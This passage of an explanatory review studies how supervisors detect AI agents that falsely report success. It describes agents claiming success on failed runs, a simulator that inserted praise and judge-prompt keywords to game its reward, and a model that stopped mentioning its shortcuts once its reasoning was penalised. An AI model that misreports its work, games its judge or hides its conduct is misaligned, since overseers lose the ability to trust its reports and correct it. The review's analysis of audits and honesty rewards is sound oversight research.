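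Some of FaithDetector's false alarms occurred because its standard of proof was too strict. In one session, an agent reported that a package installation had created a file. The installation had succeeded, such installations normally create that file, and the file had been absent beforehand. FaithDetector still flagged the claim because the agent never checked. An agent trained on that verdict might learn to run pointless checks or to leave the file out of its report.

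### Evaluators that credit claims of success

Other judges have done much worse with complete records. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined customer-service agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark where a program checks whether the final database matches what the task required. In airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success at the end of 45% to 48% of failed runs.

Five judge models from 2024 and 2025 read the conversations under several prompts and tried to tell false successes from real ones. Advani scored each judge by the probability that it rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best score under any prompt was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. With the message included, the same model scored 0.576, and giving it the full task specification raised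 that only to 0.632.

In a second comparison, Advani paired failed runs that ended in a claim of success with failed runs that ended in an honest admission of failure. The judges rated the honest run as the worse failure about 70% to 82% of the time. If these judges supplied the reward, training would teach agents to claim success when they had failed.

The labels may make the judges look weaker than they are. Advani identified false successes by searching the closing messages of failed runs for phrases such as "successfully" or "all set". An agent that broke the airline's policy by issuing a refund and then truthfully reported it would count as a false success. People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them, but they used the same definitions. The judges are also old, and FaithDetector's results suggest that newer models can use a record much better when they go through it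 claim by claim.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes what can happen when such a judge supplies the reward. Its language model simulates the environments in which agents work by predicting what a tool would return after an agent's action. In reinforcement learning, an AI judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The model learned to insert assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. Both raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

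The researchers don't report how much the scores rose, but the example is still worrying because the policy put the praise inside the simulated tool result. An agent that practised in this simulator would read the praise as evidence from the tool and could repeat it faithfully.

They made three changes. A program that checks correctness supplied part of the reward, the judge had to compare predictable content by exact match, and the judge saw only the prediction, not the policy's reasoning. The first two tie the reward to things that confident wording can't change. In an older case, recounted by Yang and colleagues, the assistant in SALMON, a method for training models with AI feedback, began appending statements that its answers were helpful or perfect. Its developers instead responded with a principle against the assistant judging its own performance.

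### What the supervisor has to read

The main remedies differ in how much evidence someone has to examine for each report.

| Remedy | What the supervisor reads | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the full record | Everything the agent did, often through a model | A long input for every report | Facts that the record omits |
| Claims linked to evidence | The report and a short extract for each claim | A little time per claim | Failures that the report omits |
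| Random audits | The full record for a sample of reports | Careful checking of the sample | Errors that the auditor can't detect |
| Separate honesty reward | A second report about the agent's conduct | An extra output and verdict in training | Errors that the agent hasn't noticed |

Full records are so long that in practice another model has to read them. The software-engineering records in *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s training data averaged about 37,000 tokens, which would take a person nearly two hours to read. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) tested models as judges on 272 records of agents using desktop software, all with fewer than 25 steps. When several combinations of model and prompt had to agree, their verdicts of success were right 89.8% of the time and their verdicts of failure 93.3%. Faulty reasoning and misread screenshots were the most common causes of the 53 errors that the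 researchers examined. The models are more than a year old, so current ones would probably do better. But no judge can recover what the record leaves out, as when a misleading formatter hides that a search was partial.

When claims are linked to their evidence, a reader needs to check only a few lines. Yang and colleagues propose that an agent claiming success should name the version the claim concerns, the conditions of the test, the record that supports the claim and whatever remains unchecked. In one of their cases, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line stating that the checker had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, then reported "All clean." That line, placed beside the claim, would have shown a reader that the check had run, but not whether it had found errors.

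Nobody has tested whether such reports lead supervisors to better decisions. The agent still chooses which extract to show. The health check of the old version would have looked convincing next to "deployed and healthy" unless the reader compared version numbers. Readers also can't tell from the links what a report leaves out, such as the 37 failed files in the backup example.

### How many reports to audit

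Random audits let a supervisor examine a few records properly and leave the rest unread. Suppose an accepted false claim of success earns 1 point, a caught one −2 and an honest report of failure 0.3. If the supervisor audits a share $a$ of reports and an audit catches a false claim with probability $d$, the false claim earns on average

$$(1-ad) - 2ad = 1 - 3ad.$$

Honesty pays more when this is below 0.3, which requires

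$$a > \frac{0.7}{3d}.$$

If audits catch 90% of false claims, an agent does better by reporting honestly once the supervisor audits more than about 26% of reports. The threshold is 27% at FaithDetector's detection rate and 39% at the baseline's. If audits catch less than about 23% of false claims, even auditing every report isn't enough to make honesty the better choice.

A supervisor can lower the threshold by changing the rewards. Raising the penalty from 2 points to 10 lowers it to about 7%. Giving a reward of 0.6 for an honest failure report lowers it to 15%, but the agent then gets only 0.4 more for succeeding than for honestly reporting failure. An agent that could do the work might learn to give up early, so the supervisor would have to audit reports of failure too.

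False alarms matter more when a checker checks everything. FaithDetector wrongly flags about 2.2% of faithful claims. If its errors are independent, a fully accurate report with six claims has about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm. If one alarm triggers the penalty, this report receives an average reward of 0.62, compared with 0.93 for an accurate report with a single claim. The agent would therefore get more reward by leaving out true and useful details.

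The 26% threshold also assumes that training responds to the average reward, which isn't true of every method. With a 30% audit rate and 90% detection, 27% of false claims get caught, so honest reports should earn more reward on average. But if GRPO compares one honest report with one false one, only which one scores higher matters, so a larger penalty has no effect. The false report scores higher 73% of the time, and training favours honesty on average only if audits cover more than 56% of reports. Larger groups and the Dr. GRPO variant each bring the threshold back towards 26%.

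Rejection sampling is worse because it trains only on the top-scoring output. If a group contains four false reports and four honest ones, audits have about a 0.5% chance of catching all four false ones. Otherwise, an uncaught false report scores highest and goes into the training data. A developer who uses this method has to check the top-scoring report before training on it.

Supervisors may prefer to audit suspicious reports first. Advani trained a simple text classifier that found 72% of false successes by flagging 10% of runs, whereas the best judge found 13%. About half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, which is acceptable when a person reads the record afterward. But the classifier would make a poor reward because it relies heavily on wording. In a small test, rewriting closing messages changed its verdict in about 20% to 25% of cases. Some audits still have to be random,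 because otherwise a policy can learn what an unsuspicious report looks like.

### A separate reward for honesty

OpenAI has tried to remove the conflict between looking successful and being honest by rewarding honesty separately. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model finishes its task and then writes a second output, a *confession*, that lists what a good answer should have achieved, whether its answer achieved it, and any doubts or judgement calls. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating doesn't lower the model's reward for the task.

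The judge of confessions can make mistakes too, but Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to satisfy it. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, cheating earns more reward on the task. Even if a false confession also fools its judge 50% of the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge recognises it more often than that. The judge should be able to do so easily, because the model can point to the exact place where it cheated.

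They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers as training went on. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

The argument is weaker when a confession reports no problem. To verify "I found nothing wrong", the judge has to search the whole task for errors, which is as hard as judging the work. A model that can predict which errors the judge will miss could earn the honesty reward by denying them.

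Confessions also depend on whether the model is aware of its error. OpenAI found that models more often failed to confess when they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. Many of the false claims in the coding study seem to come from confusion, since an agent can believe that it pushed to the right branch. The agents in those cases did find the error after a user challenged them, which suggests that an instruction to recheck the record before reporting could catch some of these errors. However, the study selected cases in which the agent came to recognize its error.

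After training on confessions, models admitted bad behaviour more often in most of OpenAI's tests, and their confessions changed little when they had behaved well. Results appeared to get worse on a test for deliberate underperformance, where most confessions admitted the wrong answers without giving the motive.

This helps a supervisor only if they read the confession. The task reward is unchanged, so if it favours "The backup completed successfully", the report to the user won't improve. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the report separately from the task. They would hold the work fixed and compare an overstated report, a faithful one and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same credit for the work, and only the faithful one should get full credit for reporting. Including the over-hedged report guards against rewarding an agent for claiming nothing. They haven't tried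 this in training, and they warn that a policy could learn to evade an imperfect detector.

### When a penalty hides the conduct

Penalising what a model writes can teach it to stop mentioning what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence from a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. Words related to taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

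If the number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled and the openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The penalty hid the behaviour far more than it reduced it. In a comparable run where the reward no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

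The objection fully applies to a supervisor who marks down reports for admitting failure. An audit is different if it penalises mismatches between the report and the record and gives some reward for admitting failure. In the audit example, an agent whose backup left out 37 files gains by saying so, but only while audits catch enough false claims. If training makes the remaining false claims harder to find and detection falls from 90% to 50%, the supervisor has to audit 47% of reports instead of 26% to keep that advantage.

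The result is also a reason to base the penalty on tool results rather than the model's reasoning. An auditor can use the backup log alone to establish that 37 files failed. The auditor can then still read the reasoning to find out why the agent left those files out of its report, and the agent has less to gain by disguising it. Training the final report could still change how a model reasons, since the same network writes both, so a developer would need to watch for shortcuts that appear in the work but not in the reasoning.
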